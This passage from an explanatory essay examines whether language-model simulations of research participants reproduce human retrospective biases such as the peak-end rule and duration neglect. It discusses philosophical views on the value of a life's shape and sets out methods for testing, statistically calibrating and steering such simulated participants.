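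Finally, the ratings have to mean the same thing throughout. Kahneman and colleagues concede that this probably wouldn't hold between someone's experiences as a baby and as an adult. It is much more likely to hold over five years of adult life, but Nora's standards could still change. After a few good concerts, she might give a lower rating to an hour she would once have called pleasant.

If we accept all this, a mixed period is good overall only when

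average pleasure / average displeasure > unpleasant hours / pleasant hours.

Nora had 900 unpleasant hours and 302 pleasant ones, including the concert, so her pleasure had to be about three times as intense as her boredom to outweigh it. It was only about twice as intense. Someone who neglects duration would miss this because they compare only the intensities. Kahneman and colleagues suspect that duration neglect partly explains why some addicts don't regret their addiction.

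The bias would therefore give the ministry a wrong answer, and it would also distort comparisons between teaching methods. A better method might get Nora to the same concert in three years, with the same mixture of dull and pleasant practice. The sum would rise from −282 to −162, because she would avoid 360 tedious hours and lose only 120 pleasant ones. The peak-end score would be 9 either way. If simulated pupils judged the two methods by that score, the ministry would conclude that the new one made no difference.

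The ministry can still use a simulated person who has the bias. If the simulated Nora gives realistic moment ratings, the ministry can add them up and ignore her final verdict, while the school uses the verdict. The problem arises if someone treats the verdict as an estimate of the sum, or if the moment ratings already resemble memories, as they might if the model learned how practice feels from musicians' memoirs.

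Even accurate moment ratings may leave something out. In *Back to Kahneman*, Read (2024) proposes two conditions for a sum of ratings to capture everything that matters about an episode. The ratings must cover everything the person feels, and the episode must not affect how the rest of the person's life feels. Colonoscopy patients rated their pain, but they may also have felt fear, hope or even curiosity. The procedure can also affect later life, as it did for Read, who had a painful colonoscopy as a student and still doubles up in fear when he recalls it. He can't think of any episode that is fully independent of the rest of a life, and provisionally concludes that the sum may be a reliable standard only for a whole life, measured with instruments that don't yet exist.

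That conclusion seems too pessimistic for comparisons between similar episodes with few lasting effects, such as two cold-water trials. The problem is more serious for the violin, because people practise largely for what comes later. Kahneman and colleagues allow for this by letting an episode extend beyond its obvious end. For example, an episode can include a safari in Kenya and the slide shows and storytelling that follow it. The pleasure of remembering then counts as part of experienced utility at the time the person feels it.

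Nora would need 94 hours at +3 to make up her deficit of 282, which will take less than two years if she plays for pleasure for an hour a week. She is less likely to make it up by reminiscing. *Forgetting to remember our experiences* (2017) reports that people overestimate how much they will look back on their experiences. They still want to look back, but the experiences come to mind less often. A simulation that stops on the night of the concert may therefore make learning the violin look worse than it is. One in which Nora fondly recalls the concert every evening would make it look better than it is.

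### What people would endorse on reflection

Nora might read her ratings, agree that most of the hours were dull, and still be glad she spent them this way. In a similar example from Read, the Vincent van Gogh of legend struggled all his life to master painting without reward, yet might have preferred that life to a happy but unremarkable one. If so, we could not learn how he valued his life from either his moment ratings or a distorted memory.

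The philosopher David Velleman, in *Well-Being and Time* (1991), argues that the value of a life doesn't depend only on how well each moment goes. He compares two lives with equal amounts of momentary well-being, one rising from a deprived childhood to a contented old age and the other falling from a blissful childhood to misery. He thinks most people would call the rising life better. Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, quotes a numerical version by the philosopher Larry Temkin, in which a life has five twenty-year stretches at well-being levels of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, or the same levels in reverse. The sums are equal, and if the falling life ended at 12 instead of 10, its sum would be higher.

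Velleman thinks that later events change the meaning of earlier ones, not simply that late happiness counts for more. When a politician wins high office after years of failure, the victory is an earned reward that makes the struggle worthwhile. If the same politician instead wins the lottery and retires, life may become just as pleasant, but the struggle was unnecessary. The later event changes what the years of failure contribute to the value of the life as a whole, even though it doesn't change how they felt at the time.

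The table compares this view with the sum and the peak-end rule, using four versions of Nora's story.

| Version | Sum of feelings | Peak-end score | Nora's effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years of practice, then the concert | −282 | 9 | Rewarded |
| The same, then an hour of stacking chairs at −1 | −283 | 4 | Rewarded |
| The same practice but no concert, then an equally pleasant evening that she won in a raffle | −282 | 9 | Wasted |
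| Three years of practice, then the concert | −162 | 9 | Rewarded |

An hour of stacking chairs more than halves the peak-end score but hardly affects the sum or the story. The raffle leaves every rating unchanged but takes away the reason for the practice. Velleman concludes that no formula applied to the ratings can give the value of a life, even one that weights dates differently. So the peak-end rule can't represent his view, although both can make a good ending important, and a simulation doesn't reproduce a person's considered values just by following the rule.

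### Does a better story justify more suffering?

One objection to Velleman is that his view can permit choosing more suffering for the sake of a better story. He accepts something close to this, since he thinks a person can rationally want to go on living with only adversity ahead if dying later would make a better end to their life story.

Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, raises the question in a medical setting. A surgeon has finished a painful procedure and could either stop or continue with milder pain, so that the patient will judge the whole procedure less bad. Broome thinks the surgeon should stop. He is more willing to follow people's own judgments about pleasure. If someone would rather leave a concert after the best piece than stay for pleasant but less exciting music, he thinks they should leave. He explains the difference by saying that pain is bad wherever it occurs, whereas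 enjoyment matters because of its value to the person enjoying it. He admits that this distinction probably can't be developed into a coherent theory.

In *The choice between current and retrospective evaluations of pain*, Beardman (2000) doubts both Broome's intuition and his explanation, and argues that the cold-water results can be interpreted in several ways that point to different values. In *Preferring more pain to less*, Perrett (1999) thinks that the results pose no serious ethical dilemma for doctors. Even a doctor who doesn't believe that the memory matters more than the pain may have a practical reason to add a milder ending, if it makes patients more willing to return for an examination that could save their lives.

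Some philosophers who think a life's shape matters try to avoid recommending extra pain. *It's Not the Slope that Matters*, by Hersch and Weltman, discusses Joshua Glasgow's suggestion that the harm of extra pain might always outweigh the benefit of a better slope. Hersch and Weltman object that well-being at each moment would then decide which life is better. They think people prefer rising lives for simpler reasons, such as wanting good things to be ahead of them and bad things behind them. In one of their examples, a genie offers to replace someone's last five years of suffering with five years of happiness. It would be strange to refuse because the change would spoil the upward slope.

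This is a good argument against valuing the slope for its own sake, but it is less effective against Velleman's view about effort. Suppose the genie offers to make Nora's practice enjoyable, with the same work and the same concert at the end. She has no reason to refuse, which suggests that the boredom added nothing. If the genie instead offers to give her the skill without any practice, she might hesitate, because she would no longer have earned the concert. In that case she values the achievement, and the tedium was only something she had to endure to reach it.

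Dorsey tries to show that a life's story can matter even if the value of a life is the sum of the value of its moments. He compares someone who worked for years to win the Heisman Trophy, an award for college football players, with someone who wanders into the ceremony and happens to win it. The moment of winning is better for the player who earned it, so a sum of well-being at each moment could include the value of the story. Brown, in *Additive Value and the Shape of a Life* (2019), replies that later events would also have to affect how good earlier moments were. Nora's dull evenings in the second year would have been better for her at the time because of how the concert went three years later, which is hard to believe.

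Brown's objection matters in practice for simulation because, even if Dorsey is right, no rating collected in Nora's second year could include the effect of a concert that hadn't happened yet. A researcher who wants to know what Nora would endorse therefore has to ask her at the end, with her record in front of her.

### Caring about an ending or forgetting what came before

Someone may prefer an experience with a good ending for several reasons. She may wrongly remember the rest as milder or shorter than it was. She may remember it correctly but give its length no weight, as most of the cold-water students seem to have done. Or she may have considered everything and care how things end. Gustafson's *Our choice between actual and remembered pain and our flawed preferences* (2000) agrees with Beardman that the cold-water results need not mean that false memories led to irrational preferences.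 But even if that explanation is wrong, people might not endorse their choice.

One way to tell whether people's retrospective preferences are mistakes is to show them what they left out and ask again. The evidence from painful episodes is mixed. People who compared descriptions of two episodes nearly always chose the one with less pain, which suggests that few of them value a milder ending enough to suffer more for it. But Wirtz and colleagues cite a report by Kahneman that people who had been through the cold-water trials still preferred the one they remembered as less painful, even after researchers explained the difference. They may have cared about the ending, or they may have trusted their memory more than the explanation.

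A thoughtful judgment can also contain the bias. In *End Effects of Rated Life Quality*, Diener, Wirtz and Oishi report that participants who rated imaginary lives neglected duration, although they had nothing to misremember. To learn what people endorse, a researcher should probably show them several versions at once, with the lengths marked. Nora could compare the three-year and five-year routes to the same concert. If she prefers the shorter one, the additional two years weren't part of what she valued. If she says the longer struggle made the concert mean more, that is at least a considered opinion.

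Two pupils with identical ratings could reasonably reach different verdicts on the five years. One might say that playing well was worth every dull evening, while another might wish she had spent the 900 tedious hours with her children. A simulation would have to predict each pupil's verdict, and it can't do that from the sum or the peak-end score. A language model may also have been trained on many stories in which perseverance pays off, so its simulated pupils could say the struggle was worthwhile more often than real ones would.

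### Real studies also ask people to look back

Researchers check simulations against data from real people, and in longitudinal studies much of that data is retrospective. Suppose the ministry surveys real violin pupils every summer, just after the school's annual concert, and asks how the past year of learning has been. On the scale from −10 to +10, they answer +4 on average, although their moment ratings would have averaged about −0.2. A simulation that produces +4 matches the survey, and one that produces −0.2 looks badly wrong, even though −0.2 is the better answer for the ministry's purpose.

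This problem will probably persist, because asking people once is much easier than prompting them several times a day. Kahneman and colleagues expected retrospective questions to remain common for this reason, and Read notes that Kahneman himself often used measures based on recollection. The best known is the day reconstruction method, in which people go back over the previous day. This relies much less on memory than a question about a whole year does.

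Kahneman and colleagues suggest asking separately how long an episode lasted and how it felt on average. If Nora says she practised for 1,200 hours and the average hour was about −0.25, multiplying the two gives −300, which is close to the true total of −282. This would prevent her from neglecting duration, but her estimate of the average could still be too positive.

People's answers may also differ from their memories. Anthis and colleagues note that research data often reflect people's wish to make a good impression, so it is hard to establish the truth a simulation should be judged against. Someone who has paid for five years of lessons may not want to call them boring in a survey. This matters little for the school if pupils give their friends the same flattering account. The ministry would need at least some real pupils to rate their practice as it happens, because agreement with the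 annual survey can't show how the practice felt.

### The right bias for the wrong reason

A simulation can also reproduce people's answers through a process unlike theirs. Anthis and colleagues call this "alienness". They cite research on simulated personality in which models matched the broad patterns in people's answers but did worse on individual questions. Likewise, a model may answer one question about the past as people do, but through a process that leads it to answer another very differently from them.

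Suppose three simulations of Nora all rate the five years as wonderful. The first applies the peak-end rule, which it learned from psychology papers. The second retrieves a few striking memories from a long diary. The third rates everything positively. If real pupils also rate the five years as wonderful, all three look equally faithful.

Their answers would differ if the circumstances changed. If the concert went badly, the cheerful simulation would still say that the years had been wonderful. If the school waited a year before asking, the simulation that applies the rule might answer as it would have the day after the concert, whereas the peak and the end seem to lose much of their influence on people within weeks. Giving the simulation that retrieves a few memories access to the full record might remove its bias, as in the example of the simulated friendship.

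How much this matters depends on what the simulation is used for. Anthis and colleagues note that some fields, such as macroeconomics, may need little detail about individual minds, while cognitive psychology depends on it. A school that asks the same question about the same course every year may only need the right answer. But researchers often want simulations to predict what would happen if conditions changed.

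For example, the school might replace the final concert with a small recital every term. This could make pupils' memories of the course worse if they remember it fondly because it ended on a superb evening, but regular recitals might please them more if they value the concert as a reward for their effort. Although the cheerful simulation was right about every pupil who took the old course, it would predict no change.

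## How can a simulation be tested for these biases and corrected?

When several simulations give the same answer for different reasons, a researcher can tell them apart by changing the episode and checking whether each one's answer changes as people's answers do. Most of the methods for this already exist. If a simulation fails, the researcher can correct its results with a small amount of human data or adjust the simulated participants.

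### Pain sequences that separate the rules

The easiest experiment to run repeats Varey and Kahneman's with new numbers. People and simulated participants read a stranger's pain ratings, taken every five minutes on a scale from 0 to 10, and judge how bad the whole episode was. Four sequences of ratings can distinguish between the main rules they might use to make that judgment.

| Pain ratings | Sum | Average | Peak-end score | Last rating |
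|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easing: 9, 5, 3, 3 | 20 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Worsening: 3, 3, 5, 9 | 20 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Steady: 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Long steady: 5 repeated eight times | 40 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A participant who sums the ratings will judge the long steady episode worst and the other three equally bad. One who averages them will judge all four equally bad. One who follows the peak-end rule will judge the worsening episode worst, the easing one second worst, and the two steady ones equally mild.

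The easing episode also shows whether a participant attends only to the last rating, as the small models in Horowitz and Plonsky's games nearly did. Such a participant would rate this episode the mildest of the four, while the peak-end rule predicts that it will be rated worse than the steady episodes.

Two more sequences, 9-3-3-5 and 3-3-9-5, test for an effect of trend. They have the same sum, peak and end, so every rule in the table gives them the same score. Someone who dislikes rising pain will judge 9-3-3-5 worse, because the pain is rising when the sequence ends, while someone who gives extra weight to everything recent will judge 3-3-9-5 worse.

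Each participant should judge only one sequence, because people notice length when they compare a short episode with a long one. In a simulation, every sequence needs a new conversation. Half of each group could see the ratings as a graph instead of a list. People take length into account when they see a graph, so a simulation that neglects it in both formats doesn't behave like them.

Duration neglect is harder to establish than the other results because it predicts no difference between the two steady episodes, and a small or noisy experiment would also find none. The analysis therefore has to measure the evidence that an effect is absent. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, use a score that does this. For people and for simulated participants, they calculate the probability that an effect is positive, negative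 or absent, given the data. The score is the probability that the two groups agree:

agreement = *h*₊*s*₊ + *h*₋*s*₋ + *h*₀*s*₀,

where *h* stands for people and *s* for the simulation. Suppose the human data make it 90% likely that length has no effect and 10% likely that longer is worse. A simulation with the same probabilities scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. One that is 90% likely to treat longer as worse scores 0.18.

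The size of an effect should be scored separately from its direction. Liu and colleagues tested ten models on 45 findings from 12 human studies. When people had shown an effect in one direction, half of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite effect. Of the simulated effects that were in the right direction, 54% were less than half or more than twice the size of the human effect.

### An afternoon that no text describes

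To test for rosy retrospection, researchers have to give participants an experience to rate, not a list of numbers. The experience should also be new to the model. A model has been trained on thousands of accounts of beach holidays, so it may reproduce how people tend to describe them once they are home.

For example, researchers could invent a card game and invite volunteers to an afternoon with a dull explanation of the rules, some practice rounds and an exciting tournament. Every fifteen minutes, the volunteers rate their current enjoyment from 0 to 10. That evening, a week later and two months later, they rate how enjoyable the afternoon was on the same scale. The researchers randomly place the tournament in the middle or at the end to test for the end effect.

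Each simulated participant is a digital twin of one volunteer, built from answers the volunteer gave beforehand. The twin receives a log of what happened to the volunteer, such as losing the second round or sitting in a hot room, but none of the volunteer's ratings. It answers the same questions as the volunteer at the same points in the afternoon. The prompt for the later questions must state how much time has passed.

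Rosiness is the later rating minus the mean moment rating, calculated separately for people and twins. Suppose the volunteers average 6.0 during the afternoon and 6.8 a week later, while their twins average 7.5 and 7.6. The twins' later rating is higher than the volunteers', but they show almost no rosy retrospection (0.1 points instead of 0.8) because their ratings during the afternoon were already too high. Researchers who collected only the later ratings would probably conclude that the twins were too rosy.

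Some volunteers should give no moment ratings, in case rating an experience changes how people remember it. If the late tournament improves memories by a fifth of a standard deviation, as the milder ending did in the colonoscopy trial, the researchers would need about 390 volunteers in each version for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. They would need only 64 in each version if the effect were half a standard deviation.

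*Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that can run the simulated half by turning a human study's procedure into a program. The "Show" command presents information to participants, and the "Ask" command poses a question and collects the answer. Ordinary code does everything else, such as assigning participants to the early or late tournament. The system can also rebuild a published study from its paper, and it flags missing or unclear details. Twelve social scientists tried this with studies they knew well and had to settle 98 such details in total. They saw the tool as a way to try out a study before collecting human data, not as a replacement for those data.

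The software's "remember=False" setting is particularly useful for moment ratings. Normally the program adds each question and answer to a simulated participant's memory. With this setting, the participant still answers from its existing memory, but the program doesn't store the new question or answer. A twin could therefore rate its enjoyment every fifteen minutes without having earlier ratings to average at the end. However, the volunteers do remember some of their ratings, and models spread their ratings differently when they can see earlier ones. Running the twins with and without the setting would show how much remembering the ratings affects the results.

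### Has the model recognised the experiment?

Even an invented card game can resemble a famous experiment closely enough for a model to guess what the researchers expect. The prompt should at least not name the effect. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) ran classic experiments with and without a label stating what they tested. One was based on Solomon Asch's work on conformity, in which several scripted participants give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line before the model answers. The open model gpt-oss-120B never conformed when the task had no label, but it conformed 83% of the time when the prompt called the task a replication of Asch's experiment. Two Llama models did not conform in either case.

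The same study shows a drawback of invented material. When gpt-oss-120B estimated real quantities, a misleading number had no effect on its typical answer. When the quantities were invented, it more or less repeated the number, which may be a sensible response rather than a bias, since it had no other information. A model that knows nothing about a card game might similarly rely on whichever sentence in the log sounds like a verdict. For comparison, people should read the same log and give their own predictions.

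Researchers can also ask the model about the original study in a separate conversation. *CogGym* (2026) asks models to name the paper, authors and year for each of 175 experiments, and to say how confident they are. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) gives a model a paper's reference and main claim, without the data, and asks for the size of the effect. It treats an answer within 0.05 standard deviations of the published figure as a sign of possible memorisation. For the cold-water experiment, a researcher could ask what share of participants chose the longer trial. If the model answers "about 69%", the result was probably in its training data.

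However, whether a model recognises a study doesn't show where its answer came from. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), an earlier version of the benchmark with 45 findings, compared whether models recognised studies with whether they reproduced the results. Two models usually identified a well-known trust game but still failed to behave like its participants. On another study, gpt-oss-120B reproduced the human result without recognising the source. A model that recognises an experiment therefore needs a second test with new material, but its first result may still be genuine.

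### Small changes in wording

A model that has learned the typical answer to a familiar text may keep giving it even when a small change to the text reverses its meaning. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) tested this with 30 short moral scenarios. They changed a few words in each and asked 374 people and four models to rate the original or the new version from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical).

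With the original wording, the average ratings of people and models were almost perfectly correlated. Rewording the 30 scenarios changed people's ratings by 2.20 points on average and GPT-4's by 0.42. For example, when "cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him" became "cut the beard off of a local elder to shave him", people's average rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4's went from −3.90 to −3.82. The correlation between ratings of the original and reworded scenarios was 0.54 for people and 0.99 for GPT-4. The ratings of Centaur, the model trained on psychological experiments, changed by 1.25 points, about as much as those of the Llama model it was built from.

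These models are now old, and newer ones may interpret wording more accurately. Many of the new scenarios were also absurd, such as closing a lift door on an elderly mosquito, so a model might treat a strange word as a typo. Schröder and colleagues did tell the models that surprising words were not errors.

In two of the scenarios, only a length of time changed. In one, a person left children alone in a car on a hot day. People's rating rose from −3.35 for two hours to −1.87 for two seconds, while GPT-4's rose only from −3.90 to −3.65. In the other, a person drove either an hour or a second out of their way to help a friend, and neither people nor GPT-4 changed their rating by much. These are moral judgments, but they reveal a problem for any test of duration neglect. A model that overlooks the word "hours" will seem to neglect duration, whereas the cold-water students mostly knew which trial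 was longer and still gave length no weight. The test should therefore end by asking how long the episode lasted.

To test the simulation, researchers should reword the card-game log in two ways. Some changes should preserve the meaning, in which case a simulated participant's evaluation should stay the same. Others should change the meaning by altering as few letters as possible, for instance from "the last round was milder" to "the last round was wilder". Evaluations from people who read both versions would show how much the simulated participant's evaluation should change.

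### Tracing a bias to its source

Yechiam and Tarabeih found that models adopt tendencies they have just read about, which suggests another control. Before the episode, some simulated and human participants read that people in this town judge an experience by how it began and how long it lasted. If the simulated participants start judging the episode that way and the humans don't, the simulation follows reported findings too readily. This would make it more plausible that its usual peak-end effect comes from psychology texts, but wouldn't prove it.

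Duration neglect could also come from the program that retrieves the twins' memories. To test this, one group of twins gets the full log of the afternoon for its later evaluation, and another gets only the five entries the program retrieves. If only the second group neglects duration, the program is causing the neglect. A third group should evaluate the afternoon without any log. If its answers are much like the others', the twins are relying on their personal descriptions or a general cheerfulness, and hardly at all on what happened.

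Researchers should look at the individual answers before calculating any effect. If every twin rates the steady episode 5 and the worsening one 7, a statistical test will give overwhelming evidence for a difference that may come from a single fixed response. Running each twin several times, with the answer options in a different order each time, would show whether the answers really vary.

### Resemblance and statistical correction

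Even if a simulation passes most of these tests, its answers may not be able to replace human ones in the next study. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) describe a heuristic approach, in which researchers show that simulated and human answers are similar in one setting and then rely on the simulation in a related setting without human data. The alternative is statistical calibration, in which researchers collect some human answers in the new study and use them to correct the simulated ones.

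Hullman and colleagues argue that resemblance isn't enough for a firm conclusion about people. The tested scenarios may have been in the model's training data while the new ones were not, in which case the test would make the model look better than it is. They cite a review of 53 studies comparing language models with human participants, only one of which checked predictions for scenarios new to the model.

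The other reason applies even to a very accurate model. Small errors can badly distort a result if they are related to what the researcher is studying. Suppose twins are right on average about the card-game afternoon, but rate it half a point too high when the tournament comes last and half a point too low when it comes in the middle. The estimated benefit of a late tournament is then a full point too large. In a simulation that Hullman and colleagues cite, labels that were 90% accurate gave an estimate that was off by about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

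A simulation that resembles people can still be good enough for exploration. A researcher with twenty possible versions of the afternoon could simulate all of them and test the most promising few with people. The risk is that models often produce effects where people show none, and a search through many versions will find some of these false effects.

### A corrected estimate

Statistical calibration needs both real and simulated answers for the same group of people. Suppose a music school has 2,000 former pupils and builds a simulated twin of each from its records. The twins rate the course 7.4 out of 10 on average. The school also picks 20 of the pupils at random and asks them in person. Their average rating is 6.1, while their twins average 6.9.

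The twins were 0.8 points too high where the school could check them, so it subtracts 0.8 from the overall figure:

7.4 + (6.1 − 6.9) = 6.6.

In general, if *f*(*X*) is the simulated answer for a person with characteristics *X*, and *Y* is the real answer, the estimate is

(1/*N*) Σ *f*(*X*ᵢ) + (1/*n*) Σ (*Y*ⱼ − *f*(*X*ⱼ)),

where the first sum covers all *N* simulated people and the second covers the *n* people who also answered themselves. This is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference, a method for combining a few reliable measurements with many predictions.

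The school doesn't just report the human average of 6.1, because these 20 pupils seem less satisfied than most. Their twins average 6.9, half a point below the average for all the pupils' twins. A gap of that size can easily arise by chance among 20 people. With several hundred, it would be suspicious, and the school should check whether its sample was really random.

The correction works only if that sample represents all the pupils. If the school hears mainly from pupils who loved the course, it will measure the wrong error and apply it to everyone else. The model must also not have been trained on the pupils' answers. When these conditions hold and the sample is reasonably large, the twins can be badly wrong without biasing the result.

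If the twins are poor predictors, giving them full weight can make the estimate less precise than the human average alone. The usual method therefore multiplies their contribution by a number *λ* between 0 and 1, chosen from the data:

6.1 + *λ* × (7.4 − 6.9).

With *λ* = 1 this gives 6.6 again. With *λ* = 0 it ignores the twins and gives 6.1.

### The human measure decides what the estimate means

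The school asked its pupils to look back, so 6.6 estimates how former pupils remember the course. Suppose the same 20 pupils had also rated their enjoyment at random moments during their lessons and practice, with an average of 5.2. Using those ratings as the human measure, the school would get

7.4 + (5.2 − 6.9) = 5.7.

Both calculations use the same twins and the same answers. The correction shifts those answers towards whatever the school measured in people, so one simulation can yield an estimate of remembered utility or of average experience. To estimate what pupils would endorse on reflection, the school would have to show the 20 pupils their own moment ratings and ask them again.

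The two estimates differ by 0.9 points, which is the pupils' rosy retrospection. The twins don't affect this difference because their 7.4 and 6.9 appear in both calculations and cancel out, leaving 6.1 − 5.2. A simulation can make an estimate of rosiness more precise only if it predicts the two human measures separately, and the school can check whether it does only by collecting both measures from some of its pupils.

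### When does this save human data?

Correcting an average is useful, but the main attraction of twins is that a study might need fewer people. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, examined when this happens. The answer depends on the correlation *ρ* between people's answers and those of their own twins. With *n* people and *N* additional twins, the best possible reduction in the variance of the estimate is

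*ρ*² / (1 + *n*/*N*).

With a very large number of twins, the proportional reduction in variance approaches *ρ*², the square of the correlation. A correlation of 0.5 could reduce the variance by 25%, as much as adding a third more participants would. A correlation of 0.1 could reduce it by only 1%.

In an experiment, the correlation has to hold among people in the same condition. If all the twins enjoy the afternoon more when the tournament comes last, they may reproduce the average effect perfectly. But to replace some of the volunteers, they also have to predict which people with the late tournament enjoyed the afternoon more than the others did.

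Wang and colleagues calculated this correlation for 12 of the experiments that Toubia and colleagues had run on people and their twins, and the median was 0.028. In the framing experiment, the effect was fairly similar in people (0.76 standard deviations) and twins (0.94). But the correlation was 0.003, so the twins could not reduce the amount of human data needed. The highest correlation in any experiment was 0.260, which could reduce the variance by at most 6.7%, about as much as adding 7% more participants would. In that experiment, the twins got the direction of the average effect wrong. In another, every twin gave the same answer, so the twins could not reduce the variance at all.

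Wang and colleagues also tested whether twins could make up the shortfall when a study recruited only 90% of the people it planned. This requires *ρ*² to exceed 0.1, which means a correlation above about 0.32. None of the 12 experiments had a correlation close enough to that, and the twins never made up the shortfall in 500 simulated attempts at each. When the researchers assumed a much smaller planned study of 128 people, the twins succeeded in 17.8% of attempts in the best experiment, partly because of chance variation in the measured correlation.

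A second dataset was a more favorable test for the twins. It covered how American Democrats and Republicans think the other party sees them, and the models knew each person's party. The best of six models, GPT-5.4, had an average correlation of 0.222, and the largest reduction in variance for any model was 6.9%. Human answers did much more to correct the models' averages. With 115 of them, GPT-4.1-mini's average error fell from 46.6 points to 7.3. Hullman and colleagues report similarly modest savings in human data elsewhere. In one study, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones helped no more than adding 1,275 human decisions would have.

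Digital twins reduce the amount of human data needed when they can predict differences between people who had the same experience, which current twins mostly can't do. The peak-end measure is a simple alternative for retrospective evaluations, because the correction works with any prediction, including one that involves no language model. In the meta-analysis by Alaybek and colleagues, this measure had a correlation of 0.58 with people's later evaluations. If a study collects moment ratings from everyone but retrospective evaluations from only some of them, such a correlation could reduce the variance by up to a third, equivalent to collecting about 50% more retrospective evaluations. A twin would have to improve on that to be worth adding.

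### Setting the strength of a bias

A statistical correction comes after the simulation ends, which is too late if the bias affects what happens during it. Suppose simulated pupils decide every summer whether to take another year of lessons. If they remember the past year too accurately, too many may quit, and adjusting the final ratings won't restore the lessons they missed. In such cases, the simulated participants themselves need to have the same bias as real people.

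*CoBRA* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2025), a paper accepted for the CHI 2026 conference on human-computer interaction, describes a tool for measuring and adjusting biases in simulated participants. A researcher chooses how strong a bias should be. The tool measures the bias with a classic experiment, adjusts the simulated participant and measures again until the bias matches the chosen strength. It covers four biases: deference to authority, following the majority, seeking confirmation, and framing. It does not cover any of the three retrospective biases, but its developers designed it so that others could add more biases.

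The measurement is a score from 0 to 4. Each question has five possible answers, worth 4 points for the most biased and 0 for the least, and the score is the average weighted by how likely the participant is to give each answer. For an end effect, the question could ask which of two episodes was worse, 3-3-5-9 or 9-5-3-3. "The first, by far" would be worth 4 points, "the same" 2, and "the second, by far" 0. If a participant gives the five answers with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20%, 5% and 5%, it scores

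4 × 0.40 + 3 × 0.30 + 2 × 0.20 + 1 × 0.05 + 0 × 0.05 = 2.95.

The tool can change the score in three ways: by stating a level in the prompt, such as "level 40% out of 100%", by fine-tuning the model on biased and unbiased answers, or by altering the numbers inside the model as it runs. To do the last, Liu and colleagues run the model with instructions to be biased, with instructions to be unbiased and with neither, and find the direction in which its internal state shifts as the bias grows. Adding a multiple of that direction to the internal state makes the participant more or less biased. Fine-tuning and altering the internal state require access to the model's internals, so users of commercial models can usually use only the prompt.

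One demonstration shows why ordinary instructions are not enough. Simulated social media users read up to 15 gloomy posts and then wrote one of their own. When the prompt said they had "no", "little", "some" or "much" tendency to follow the majority, there was almost no consistent order in how gloomy the four groups' posts were. When the tool instead set the tendency by changing the model's internal state, users with a higher setting wrote gloomier posts after reading the same number of posts.

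The settings also carried over between experiments. Liu and colleagues adjusted the framing effect on questions about insurance and tested it on questions about a disease outbreak. Higher settings gave a stronger effect in both for all ten characters they tried. That may be an easy test, because both sets of questions ask the participant to choose between a positive and a negative description of much the same facts. Moving from pain ratings to an afternoon of card games would be a harder test.

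The harder problem for retrospective biases is choosing the setting. How much weight people give to the end of an experience varies with the kind of experience and the delay before they judge it, so a setting that matches their judgments of pain may be wrong for small gifts. Researchers would need human data to choose the setting for one kind of episode, and more data to check that it holds for others.

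Liu and colleagues also warn that a researcher could keep adjusting a bias until the simulation gives the desired result. They recommend registering the settings in advance where possible, and varying them systematically. For the music school, a researcher would run the simulation with no end effect, with the best estimate of the effect in humans, and with a stronger effect, then report how many pupils return each summer in each case.
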